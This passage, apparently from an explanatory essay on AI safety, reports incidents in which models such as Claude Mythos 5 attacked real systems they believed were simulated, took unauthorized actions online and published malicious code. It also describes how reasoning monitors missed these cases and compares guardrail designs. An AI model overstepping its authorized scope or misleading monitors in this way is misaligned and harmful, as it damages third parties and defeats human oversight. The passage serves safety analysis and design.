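- **Claude Mythos 5** kept attacking when the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the history of the task, were much more likely to recognize a real system.
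- **Claude Opus 4.7** had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized this.
- **An internal research model** had stopped when it realized that its target was real, but in most of the reruns it carried on.

Anthropic also tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. In a simulated reconstruction of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time.

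In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident that a sandbox leak can't explain. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it took unauthorized actions there.

LeCun's guardrails would not automatically prevent such behavior. A hard constraint against breaking into real systems would not apply if the planner wrongly classified its surroundings as simulated. LeCun's design keeps the world model separate from the task cost, so if developers also train the two separately, a planner might be less prone to conclude that a system is simulated because that would help it complete its task. Bengio's guardrail could block an attack if there were even a 5 percent chance that the target was real. It would also block many legitimate exercises, because a good simulation is hard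 to tell from a real system.

A filter outside the agent can avoid this problem by allowing connections only to the machines in the exercise. Engineers can verify such a filter, and it works regardless of what the agent concludes about its surroundings. But an agent that maintains public software needs permission to publish updates, and it could use that permission to publish malicious code, as Mythos 5 did. To block only malicious updates, the filter would need a definition of malicious code and a reliable way to predict what each update would do on other people's computers.
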